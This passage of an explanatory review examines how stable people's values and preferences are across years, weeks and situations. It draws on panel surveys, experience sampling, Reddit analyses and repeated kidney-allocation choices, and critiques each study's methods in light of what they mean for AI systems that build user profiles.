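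In the Dutch panel in 2008, Millennials scored about 0.98 points higher on stimulation and 0.55 higher on hedonism than the oldest generation, born between 1925 and 1945, after allowing for gender and education. Over the next twelve years, the Millennials' lead on stimulation shrank by about 0.65, but their lead on hedonism didn't shrink. So the age difference in stimulation probably comes largely from ageing, and the one in hedonism from generation, although Schwartz had expected hedonism to decline with age. With only the 2008 survey, both values would have seemed to fade with age.

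Other changes are harder to attribute to one cause. Security rose in the three younger generations at once, and Leijen and colleagues mention the financial crisis, terrorism and the arrival of refugees as possible reasons. In the German study, openness to change fell while participants were starting families, but this period overlapped with the financial crisis. The participants were all born within about thirteen years of each other, so the study can't show whether the crisis had the same effect on older or younger people.

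Smallenbroek and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of the German household survey that shows how an age curve can mislead. In data from 1990 to 1995, the importance of family goals peaked at around age 30 and was lower at around 60. In data from 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age but then stayed about level. A researcher with only the first dataset might have concluded that family goals become less important as people age beyond 30, which the second dataset contradicts.

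### Stability depends on the value's importance

In the Australian panel of 2017–2019, the value of money and possessions was most stable among the people who cared most about it, and most other values show the same pattern. Across all 20, the stability that Lake and colleagues estimated averages about 0.35 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.77 at the 80th. The higher figure is about the same as for personality traits, which were roughly equally stable at every level. (These "quantile correlations" use the whole sample and weight it differently at each point, so 0.77 isn't the ordinary correlation among people who rate a value highly.)

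Lake and colleagues think this happens because people act on the values they care about, and each action strengthens the value. People act on minor values less often, so circumstances can change those values more easily.

The exceptions were the benevolence and security values. At the 80th percentile, both benevolence values had a stability of only 0.50, and the two security values had stabilities of 0.50 and 0.58. The sample as a whole also rated these four values most important. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead people to behave kindly whatever their own priorities are. Many people may also have scored near the top, which would leave little room to tell them apart. Either way, designers of user models can't assume that someone's top priority won't change just because it ranks first.

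### Do the changes last?

Kiley and Vaisey's two models, settled dispositions and active updating, make different predictions about a third wave. Suppose Joan answers a question with a 3 in 2006 and a 5 in 2008. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best forecast for 2010 is their average, 4. If she updates actively, the 3 adds nothing once the 5 is known, so the best forecast is 5. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight to give the second answer, relative to the first, when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a weight near 1 indicates that changes persist.

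They did this for 183 questions from the American General Social Survey. Most weights were between 0.5 and 0.6, and answers to about 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating. When asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two waves. In the third wave, 147 of them gave the new answer again, whereas about half, or 129, would have done so if all the changes had been temporary.

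Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low, because some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If everyone who made a lasting change repeated the new answer and half of the others did so by chance, about 37 people made a lasting change, which is still under 2% of the sample.

Lasting change was more common on some subjects than others. It appeared on all six questions about gay rights, in years when public opinion and party positions on gay marriage were shifting. Lasting switches between political parties were also more common than lasting moves between liberal and conservative. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that public commitments help a change last, as when someone who starts going to church makes friends there and has a reason to return. On a few questions, including whether most people can be trusted,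 lasting change disappeared after age 30. But on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, it was more common among older people.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes this picture. Besides objecting that four years are too short to catch slow change, it argues that the updating model is too narrow, because an experience in childhood may not affect someone's views on family life until they have a family of their own. The study proposes a third model, in which each person has their own starting level and their own trend:

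answer = personal level + personal trend × years + fluctuation

Of the three models, the one with personal trends did best on 297 of 428 measures from panels that lasted up to 36 years. Settled dispositions did best on 112 and active updating on none. The changes were small, so this is weaker evidence against settled dispositions than it may seem. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, puts the average change at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

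Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that the two sides had been asking whether people change when they should have asked how much. They fitted the model with personal trends to 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and split the variance in the answers into three parts:

| Source of variance | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
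| Lasting change during the survey | 3–8% |
| Temporary fluctuation and error | 22–37% |

Leaving out the last part, lasting change made up about 9% of the remainder on the median question and at most 26% on any question. It was largest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in specific leaders, and close to zero for religious identification and views on gender roles. It was also smaller among college graduates than non-graduates on over 80% of the American questions.

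The method counts only straight-line trends as lasting change. If Joan cared more about security for five years and then went back to her old level, most of that would count as fluctuation. The "stable" part also includes any change from before the survey began. Most of the questions concern attitudes and habits, which are narrower than Schwartz's values. For those broader values, the Dutch correlations are better evidence, and they also suggest that most of the movement is temporary and a small part lasts.

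### Life events

Averages like these could hide large changes in the few people who had a child, emigrated or fell ill. Studies of such events often report small effects or don't give their size. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study of moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's standpoint. The largest effect in that study came from completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences, which shifted people's position on relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who had no college degree.

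The average effect of parenthood on values could be close to zero even when many parents change, if mothers and fathers move in opposite directions. Buchinger found that men already gave more importance to career success than women did, and less to family goals, and that having children widened this difference. Among the German activists, 81% had no children in 1999 and 63% had some by the last wave. Smallenbroek and colleagues suspect that work and family explain the dip in openness during those years, but they didn't compare parents with non-parents.

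Lake and colleagues cite studies in which adults' values changed after they emigrated and during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they don't report how large the changes were. There is even less evidence about illness and retirement. Leijen and colleagues mention physical decline and retirement as possible causes of value change but don't estimate the effect of either.

It is also hard to know whether the event or the change in values came first. Joan may have taken the office job because she had already come to care more about a settled life. A researcher who compared office workers with travelling sales staff would then mistake a cause of the job change for its effect. There is some evidence that people choose events in this way. *Do core motives differ from broad personality trait dimensions in their changeability* followed 3,150 people over three waves and looked at 21 kinds of life event.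 Broad motives such as growth and self-protection, which are closely related to values, were better than personality traits at predicting who would go through an event.

Selection and change can also work together. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that measured the values of English police trainees before their training and nine months later. Trainees who already held certain values strongly seemed more likely to develop them further. If this is common, events may often strengthen values people already hold, and a system that knows Joan's values before she changes jobs has some idea of how they will change.

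### From years to months

A developer usually wants to know whether a profile from March will still be right in September. The panels suggest that most adults' values undergo very little lasting change over six months. Even if steady drift explains the whole decline in the Dutch correlations, people's true positions six months apart would correlate at about 0.99. So if Joan's answers in March and September differ noticeably, fluctuation or error is a more likely explanation than lasting change, unless something important happened to her in between.

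That reasoning is weaker for users in their early twenties, because these samples include few people that age. The average age at the start was 50 in the Dutch panel and 54 in the Australian one.

It is also weaker for narrow preferences, because what a preference refers to can change while the words stay the same. When Kiley and Vaisey looked at confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch, the second answer had a weight of 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two waves, and 0.57 in a panel that fell entirely under President Obama. A note that Joan trusts her manager's judgement would go out of date just as abruptly when she gets a new manager.

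The panels can't show what happens within a year, because even their closest waves are about a year apart. A worry that occupies Joan for two months would be counted as fluctuation, along with answers to misread questions, but an assistant she uses every day would have to deal with it throughout. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, tested Kiley and Vaisey's approach with waves three months apart, and they warn that lasting change is less likely to appear over so short a period. Even those waves could miss Joan's worry if it began after one and faded before the next.

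## Variation from one situation to the next

How much a person cares about something can also change within an hour. Joan may think of little but safety while she drives home in fog, and not think of it at all at dinner with friends. Fog would affect her the same way tomorrow, so her values haven't drifted. But an assistant that observed her once in the car and once at dinner would record very different values for her.

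### A trait as a distribution of moments

The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a personality trait is a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts and introverts are both quiet at some times and talkative at others, but extraverts are talkative more often. If values work the same way, Joan's concern for security is the distribution of how much security matters to her from moment to moment, and each observation is one draw from it.

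Harry and colleagues, who studied the Reddit posts, summarise Fleeson's results as intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.20 to 0.40 for personality, so most of the variance in people's moment-to-moment behaviour was within persons. If the ICC is 0.27 and scores follow a bell curve, observing two randomly chosen people once each will correctly show which one has the higher average about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

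### Values rated seven times a day

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to values, distinguishing value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters during a particular activity). A phone app prompted 374 Polish participants seven times a day for a week, at random times between 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it, on a scale from 1 to 4. For security, they rated how important it had been to "avoid danger". Participants reported 13,873 activities, or about 37 per person.

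They first centred each person's ratings to find the activities most closely tied to each value. Travelling by car, bus, train or plane made up 21% of the activities in which security stood out most. Watching television made up 23% of the activities in which enjoyment stood out most, and preparing for school made up 18% for achievement. A system that observed Joan only while she was driving between customers could well classify her as an anxious person.

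Participants said other people or circumstances had imposed 4,254 of the activities, almost a third. Skimina and colleagues left these out because they assumed such activities don't reflect a person's true values. An assistant that learns from Joan's requests at work would have to make the same distinction, but a request for a cautious contract clause doesn't show whether the caution is hers or her manager's.

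A system can infer the wrong value even from a freely chosen activity. Skimina's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, gives the example of prayer. People who pray tend to value tradition, but don't especially value benevolence, or caring for those close to them. Benevolence becomes more important to them while they are praying, perhaps because they are praying for their families. If Joan mentioned during a church service that she was thinking of her sister, a system might record that she came because she values benevolence, when she came because she values tradition.

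Skimina reports that value states vary both within and between people, as personality states do, and that their usual order of importance differs substantially from that of value traits. Some of that difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. Participants rated power by how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and eating and sleeping were among the activities that scored highest on it. Skimina and colleagues acknowledge that Schwartz defines power differently, as control over people and resources. The participants were young (24 on average) and mostly women, so the most common activities may differ in other groups.

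Schwartz's circle seems to hold from moment to moment. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, used the same participants to check whether opposed values conflict during a single activity, and the dissertation reports that the circle appeared in freely chosen activities. However, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, object that most tests of the circle simplify by comparing people with one another. Even if people who value security more than others also tend to value tradition more, it doesn't follow that one person values tradition more at the times when she is more concerned about security.

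### Does state beat trait on Reddit?

The Reddit study tried to measure the same kind of variation in text, using three posts from each user. Its 26 scales cover five personality traits, Schwartz's ten values, five measures of motivation and psychological needs, and six kinds of risk-taking. The ICC averaged 0.27 across all the scales and ranged from 0.26 to 0.30 for the values. Harry and colleagues concluded that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do.

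This conclusion is much weaker than it looks, and not only because the within-person share includes measurement error. Suppose users had no stable differences at all. The averages of their three posts would still differ by chance, with a variance one third as large as the variance between single posts. If a researcher counts those chance differences as differences between people, the ICC comes out as

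(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The published figures are barely above that. It would also explain why all 26 scales had nearly the same ICC. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimate the between-person share, but say this makes their finding conservative, since the true within-person share would be even larger. That is correct, but the additional within-person variance could just as easily be error as variation in state.

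A later paper, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), corrected the bias for the five personality traits, and the average ICC fell to 0.013. The same correction would reduce the ICCs for the ten values to between 0.02 and 0.09. An ICC of 0.013 would mean that stable differences between people account for only about 1% of the variance in personality, which is hard to believe given that scores on personality questionnaires in the Australian panel correlated at 0.75 over two years. More likely, the posts, which had a median length of 186 words and were scored by software, reveal very little about their authors' personalities.

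Harry and colleagues also sorted the posts into six psychological types. They found that 95% of users had posts in at least two types, and 51% had posts in three. Sorting the posts at random into six equally common types would have given 97% and 56%. Both random figures would be lower if some types were more common than others, so these results give little reason to think that the types capture anything lasting about a person.

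Some of the variation follows the situation. Posts in a personal finance forum scored higher on security and achievement than posts in a general forum, and posts in forums about depression and suicide scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and distressed. The differences had the same direction under both scoring methods. But someone who asks how to build up savings will mention safety whatever their values are, and a language model that fills in a questionnaire for them may be scoring the topic rather than the person. When Harry and colleagues subtracted each forum's average from its posts, the ICC fell from 0.273 to 0.266. It would have risen if differences between forums explained much of the variation within people.

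### Can language models tell the states apart?

Harry and colleagues then tested whether language models adapt to a person's psychological state. They gave GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, all released in 2024, 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas. The models answered each question once without a profile and once with each of six profiles, such as an anxious person with little confidence or an ambitious one. The team scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers.

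Adding a profile moved the answers an average of 0.21 away from those given without one, and the distance was about the same for every profile (0.19 to 0.22). Harry and colleagues concluded that the models respond to the presence of a profile but give essentially the same answer whichever one it is. That doesn't follow, because two sets of answers can be equally far from the answers without a profile and still differ from each other. Even the pair of profiles with the most similar answers had a similarity of only 0.83, so their answers differed almost as much from each other as from the answers without a profile. Some of that difference may be chance, since each model answered only once per profile.

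The models also had to answer as the person described, which tests whether they can play a role. An assistant has to respond to Joan without pretending to be her. The six profiles came from different users, so the experiment can't show whether a model would detect that Joan is anxious today after being confident yesterday.

The study also tested three reward models, which score answers during language model training. When the team attached a profile of the user to an otherwise identical answer, one reward model raised its score for all six profiles and the other two lowered it for all six. Since each model's score changed in the same direction for every profile, most of the effect seems to come from adding any profile at all. Harry and colleagues instead emphasise that the reward models disagreed about vulnerable users.

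### Should identity be a state?

Harry and Feng argue that simulated people need an identity that changes with the situation. They use "identity" for someone's sense of belonging to a social category, such as employee, parent or friend, together with the norms for how people in that category act. They write behaviour as

behaviour = f(stable attributes, active identity, situation) + noise

Most simulations give a language model a persona, a written profile that stays the same throughout. Harry and Feng offer a proof that no such persona can reproduce what is peculiar to one person's reactions, however detailed the profile or large the model. The argument goes roughly as follows:

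1. Take a person's behaviour in each situation, and remove both the person's average and the situation's average. What remains is how this person reacts differently to this situation. In a simulation with a fixed persona, it can depend only on the persona, the situation and chance.
2. Split the real person's remainder into a part that is typical of people like them and a part that is theirs alone.
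3. Assume that neither the persona nor the choice of situations carries any information about the second part. Then the simulated remainder can't correlate with it.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. The first step establishes that a larger model can't recover information it never received, but a fixed persona can contain that information. If Joan's profile read "cautious about contracts, reckless on holiday", the model could use it to see how she differs from one situation to another, even though the profile never changed. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's own behaviour across situations would break the assumption.

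Their alternative seems to face the same limit. It stores a person's attributes and a set of possible identities, then uses the situation to choose among them. The stored information is as fixed as any persona, so the simulation still depends only on that information, the situation and chance. It could reproduce Joan's peculiarities only if someone had observed her in several situations and recorded what they learned in the system.

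The tests don't favour either design clearly. Harry and Feng simulated the Reddit users with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared the share of variance between people, and how well each simulation matched individual users' particular reactions:

| | Share between people | Correlation with individual reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.013 | |
| Fixed persona | 0.909 | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona, forum named | 0.799 | 0.025 |
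| Identity chosen by situation | 0.285 | 0.004 |

The fixed personas were far too consistent, and choosing an identity for each situation brought the share much closer to the real figure. But the real figure includes noise from scoring short posts, while the simulated people rated themselves directly, so some of the gap would remain even if a simulation were perfect. The correlations in the last column are all close to zero, and the test couldn't reliably detect correlations below about 0.04.

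Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, which had found that the appeal of an advertisement for a clinical trial depended on both its theme and the reader's trust in the healthcare system. The fixed persona got the direction right for five of six effects, but adding a sentence about the theme reduced that to none. The changing identity got two right, fewer than the three that guessing would get on average. These simulations therefore add little to the case for treating identity as a state, which rests mainly on the psychology behind it.

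### Why averages can still be stable

Values can be stable overall and still vary from moment to moment. In Fleeson's account, the centre of a person's distribution can stay the same while individual moments vary widely. Harry and Feng's formula also includes a stable part. Questionnaires such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire ask what a person is like in general, so respondents presumably average across moments to some extent. That would help explain how answers can stay fairly similar for years even though the importance of a value changes several times a day.

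Averages also seem to predict behaviour better than single moments. Skimina found that personality and values were more strongly related to what people did over a year than to what they did in one week. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants reported the week's activities as they happened but recalled the year's in a questionnaire, and someone who sees herself as adventurous may remember having more adventures. Still, we would expect this difference if passing influences cancel out over time.

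### How many occasions are enough?

The ICC shows how fast they cancel out. With an ICC of 0.27, a single occasion has a reliability of 0.27. Averaging over *n* occasions leaves the variance between people unchanged and divides the variance within them by *n*, so the reliability of the average is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73 / n)

For ten occasions, this gives 0.27 / 0.343 = 0.79. Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula. The corrected Reddit data don't support 0.27 as an estimate, but it falls within the range that Fleeson's work found for personality. The result depends heavily on the ICC:

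| Occasions averaged | ICC 0.013 | ICC 0.20 | ICC 0.27 | ICC 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Suppose an assistant scores Joan's concern for security from 1 to 6 in each conversation, and its users average 3.5. If she scores 5.5 in her first conversation, the best estimate of her usual level is 3.5 + 0.27 × 2 = 4.0. If she averages 5.5 over ten conversations, the best estimate is 5.1.

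Detecting drift is harder. Again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5, the reliable change index would require two of Joan's conversations to differ by about 3.6 points to count as a change. With ten conversations in each period, a difference of 1.1 points between the averages would be enough. A fall from 5.5 to 3.5 is therefore weak evidence of drift if it comes from one conversation in each period, but fairly strong evidence if it comes from ten in each.

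The ten occasions have to be separate. Ten messages from the foggy drive home all reflect the same situation, so they provide little more information than one would. A week of prompts has a similar weakness, because exams or an illness could affect all seven days. A developer would do better to spread the same number of observations over several weeks and different parts of Joan's life.

More observations won't help if the mix of situations changes between the two periods. Suppose Joan always scores 5 when she talks to the assistant about work and 3 when she talks about her free time. In March, 70% of her conversations are about work, so she averages 4.4. By October she has started using the assistant to plan holidays, only 30% are about work, and her average is 3.6. With enough conversations, the assistant could measure this fall very precisely, even though Joan reacts to each situation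 exactly as she did before. To check for drift, it should compare her work conversations in March with those in October, and do the same for her free time.

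## The same people asked again over days and weeks

To check fairly for drift, an assistant has to compare what Joan says about the same kind of topic at different times, so it must wait until she brings that topic up twice. Researchers can ask her the same question again. Two recent projects did this with their participants over periods for which a developer might keep a profile. In one, people made the same choices up to ten times within two weeks, and in the other, they rated the same preferences seven times in 13 weeks.

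### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of invented patients who each needed a kidney, and asked which patient should have priority for the only one available. They described each patient by eight features: dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, daily drinks before the diagnosis, past serious crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. A session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. People could take part in up to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

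Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. In one of the easy pairs, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but B had the advantage on the other seven features. For example, B had two dependents and had spent seven years on the waiting list, while A had no dependents and had spent one year on it. In one of the hard pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features. A had waited longer and had no criminal record, while B had more dependents and would gain more years. A choice like this is a preference and not a value, though a person's values presumably influence it.

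The results cover the 404 people who had at least three valid sessions. For each repeated pair of patients, the team measured response instability, the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose less often. It averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the pair, and was lowest for the two easy pairs.

Those figures understate how often two answers differ. If Joan picks patient A 80% of the time, her instability is 20%, but two of her answers picked at random will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. (For a group with an average instability of 20%, the figure is between 20% and 32%. It is lowest if some people answer at random and the rest always give the same answer.) Someone who answered by flipping a coin would have an average instability of 38% over ten answers and 34% over six, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual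 one. So on the least stable pair, the average participant was more than halfway from perfect consistency to flipping a coin.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had run two smaller versions of the study, with up to ten sessions in two weeks, and analysed the answers of 19 people in one and 52 in the other. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals also repeated their own answers about 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided the larger group, instability was 12% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

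Accidental selections can't explain much of this. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

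People seem to change their answers about as much on other moral questions. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants in three waves, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of the participants switched between "should" and "should not". A summary of the three-wave study, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), gives a correlation of 0.6 or a little more between the ratings in the first two waves.

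### Close calls

To see what made answers unstable, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature. They used the scoring formula from preference training, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends on the gap between their scores. The smaller the gap between a person's scores for two patients, the less stable their answers were. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer. Because the instability depends on how people make the decision, the team concluded that it isn't just random noise.

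But random noise would produce the same link with difficulty. Under the formula, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 3 will choose the higher-scoring one 95% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5. Her priorities never change, yet her choices look much less stable when the scores are close.

Part of the link may also come from how the team measured difficulty. If Joan clicked at random, her estimated weights would be close to zero, so every pair would look like a close call for her. She would also appear to be weighing all eight features, since none would predict her clicks much better than any other. Boerstler and colleagues avoided the first problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and stability still correlated with the gap in scores at 0.43 on the divisive pairs. So close calls probably do produce less stable answers, but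 they would do so even if nobody's priorities had changed.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. A system that builds a user model from choices and picks its questions efficiently will therefore collect many of the answers that the user is least likely to repeat.

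### Did people change their rules?

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to all 60 of a person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction about 10,000 new pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The rank correlation was −0.12, so elapsed time accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how well the models agreed. If people's priorities had drifted substantially over the two weeks, we would expect a clearer decline. Most of the disagreement seems to have been present after a day or two.

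Even the slight decline may not be drift. Longer gaps are more likely to include the first session, when people were still working out how to approach the task. Someone who settled on a rule by the second session and then stuck to it would also show lower agreement, on average, over longer gaps.

A larger problem is that 60 answers are too few to pin down eight weights. Two models of the same person will disagree even if that person followed the same rule both times, because each session had different random pairs. To measure this effect in their own studies, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker who applied one fixed rule without error, such as always favouring whoever had waited longer and considering dependents only to break a tie. They then fitted models to this decision-maker's answers to the same pairs participants had seen.

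| Agreement between models | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decision-maker, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same real person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different real people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the larger study, models of the same real person disagreed on about 20% of pairs, and models of an invented person who never changed disagreed on about 11%, so more than half of the apparent change could be sampling error. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9 points as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, a real person with a fixed rule who wavers on close calls would also produce more disagreement than the invented person, who never wavers. A better benchmark would give the invented person the same amount of noise as the real one. The later study by Keswani and colleagues has the same number of answers per session and no benchmark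 of this kind.

The table understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. It puts the difference at only about 6 points, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising. But they trained the models that compare different people on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data as they used for the models that compare people with themselves. Those models therefore contain less sampling error, which raises the measured agreement between strangers.

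### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues suspected that different people change in different ways, so they split the participants at the median on each of their two measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 |

A median split labels half of the people unstable, however consistent the whole group is. The formula for model agreement may have distorted the groups further. It sums the agreement between consecutive sessions, so a person with five sessions gets four terms and a person with three gets only two. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who missed sessions would tend to be labeled unstable.

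In both groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have got tired and started looking only at what mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, much as Slovic's view of preferences suggests. Keswani and colleagues think a system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. One way to tell the two apart would be to look within sessions, since tiredness should build up over the 22 minutes and wear off by the next session, while a settled preference should carry over.

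The people who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout, and Keswani and colleagues report that the weights they gave these features shifted strongly over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. The correlation is weak evidence of this, because their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, and such a total can only rise, even if every change is sampling error. The third group, with unstable answers but stable models, seem to have kept the same priorities and wavered when the two patients came out nearly equal.

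### Predicting the next choice

Developers care most about whether a model trained on someone's answers can predict that person's other answers. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. It made more errors than the personal models in all four groups, but its error rate differed by only 5 points between the most and least stable people.

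The 16 points partly result from how the team formed the groups, because people selected for inconsistent answers will be hard to predict for that reason alone. If Joan chooses the same patient only 80% of the time, no model can predict her choice on that pair with less than 20% error.

The team also tested for change more directly by training a model on one session and tracking its errors through the later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. In the appendix figures for models trained on the first session, errors in the least stable group started about 10 points above those in the most stable group, and the gap widened by about 3 points over the next 240 questions (assuming the team's regression used natural logarithms). But with models trained on the second session, errors grew faster in the most stable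 group.

Most of the difference between the groups was therefore present as soon as training ended. Retraining the model every few days would do little to reduce that part, because new answers would be just as noisy. Asking about the same pair several times would help more, since it would at least show which answers the system shouldn't rely on.

The results may also overstate how consistent people are. Of the 1,410 participants, 183 failed attention checks and many more didn't complete enough sessions, which left 404 (29%) in the analysis. Only 132 completed all five sessions. People who keep coming back to compare kidney patients are probably more careful than average, so a random group of users could well be less consistent.

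### Why did the answer change?

The study's design allowed for a better test of change. Each of the six pairs came up twice in every session, so Keswani and colleagues could have compared how often two answers from the same session disagreed with how often two answers from different sessions did. Like two half-questionnaires on the same evening, the paired answers would show how much of the inconsistency arises at the moment of choice and how much comes from changes between sessions. (People might recognise a pair that they saw ten minutes earlier, which would make answers from the same session look too consistent.)

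Instead, they combined all the answers to a pair into one figure and did not report the two rates separately in the article or its appendices. Boerstler and colleagues also repeated pairs within sessions in their larger study, and they too published only a combined figure. Anyone with the raw data could calculate the two rates in an afternoon, and we would probably learn more about drift from them than from the models.

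Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a series of choices can't reveal a person's reasons. They asked the people who completed all five sessions to rate the features and describe their strategy, but only once, at the end. If anything, these accounts matched the choices least well for the people with the most stable answers, who claimed to consider many features but relied on a few. So it isn't clear that people could have explained why their answers changed, even if someone had asked at the time.

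Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, looked for such reasons directly and found that they could not easily explain why people's moral judgements changed. He also found that judgements about sacrificing people were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. The questionnaires are closer to what psychologists mean by values, so wavering over days doesn't seem limited to hard choices between particular people.

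### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The two weeks of kidney questions may have passed without any major change in participants' lives. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, wanted to know what happens to people's preferences when something in their lives does change. They were building a test of whether language models notice that a user has changed, and needed their simulated users to change about as often as real people do.

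In one study, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. In each survey, they rated the same 52 preferences from 1 to 7 and forecast their ratings for the remaining surveys. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. The published dataset has 83,024 ratings.

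Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, in either direction. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be to count:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Ratings that moved, out of six | Average size of those moves |
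|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

The same answers could support the claim that most new experiences change people's preferences or the claim that very few do, depending on how large a move counts as a change. A one-point move may only reflect hesitation between a 5 and a 6. Three points is a sensible threshold for a large change because it is the distance from neutral to the end of the scale, but choosing it is still a judgment. The last column isn't independent evidence that the changes were large, since moves of at least three points must average at least three.

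Li and colleagues set the upper limit at five to match their simulation, in which an event changes two to five preferences. This limit excludes any event after which all six ratings moved. Such events could be fairly common when a one-point change counts, so 69.6% probably underestimates how often at least two ratings moved.

The table also gives a rough idea of how often a single preference changes. In the events that met the three-point standard, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved that far. From these events alone, at least 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or about 8%, of all the ratings tied to an event moved three points or more in two weeks. Participants had picked these preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so the rate for a randomly chosen preference may well be lower.

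### How much would have changed anyway?

Some ratings would have moved by three points even if nothing had happened, so the 17.5% is not the share of events that caused a change. If nobody's preferences had changed, but each rating had a 13% chance of moving that far through noise, independently of the others, 17.5% of events would still have met the standard.

However, noise of that sort would not fit the rest of the table. If it were equally strong for everyone and followed a bell curve, about 70% of events should have passed at two points and about 1.5% at four, but the actual shares were 45.7% and 6.6%. Large moves are more concentrated in a minority of events or people than uniform noise would predict. The people behind those moves may have had experiences that really changed their preferences, or some of them may have filled in the surveys carelessly.

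Li and colleagues don't compare the 17.5% with a similar figure for people who went through no such event, but there are several ways to get one from their data. One is to use the planned events that fell through, since participants had picked and rated six preferences for those too. The team left delayed, cancelled and postponed events out of its main estimate. If, say, 12% of the events that never took place also met the three-point standard, the events would explain only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. This comparison would be imperfect, because whatever made someone cancel, such as illness or lack of money, could also change what they like.

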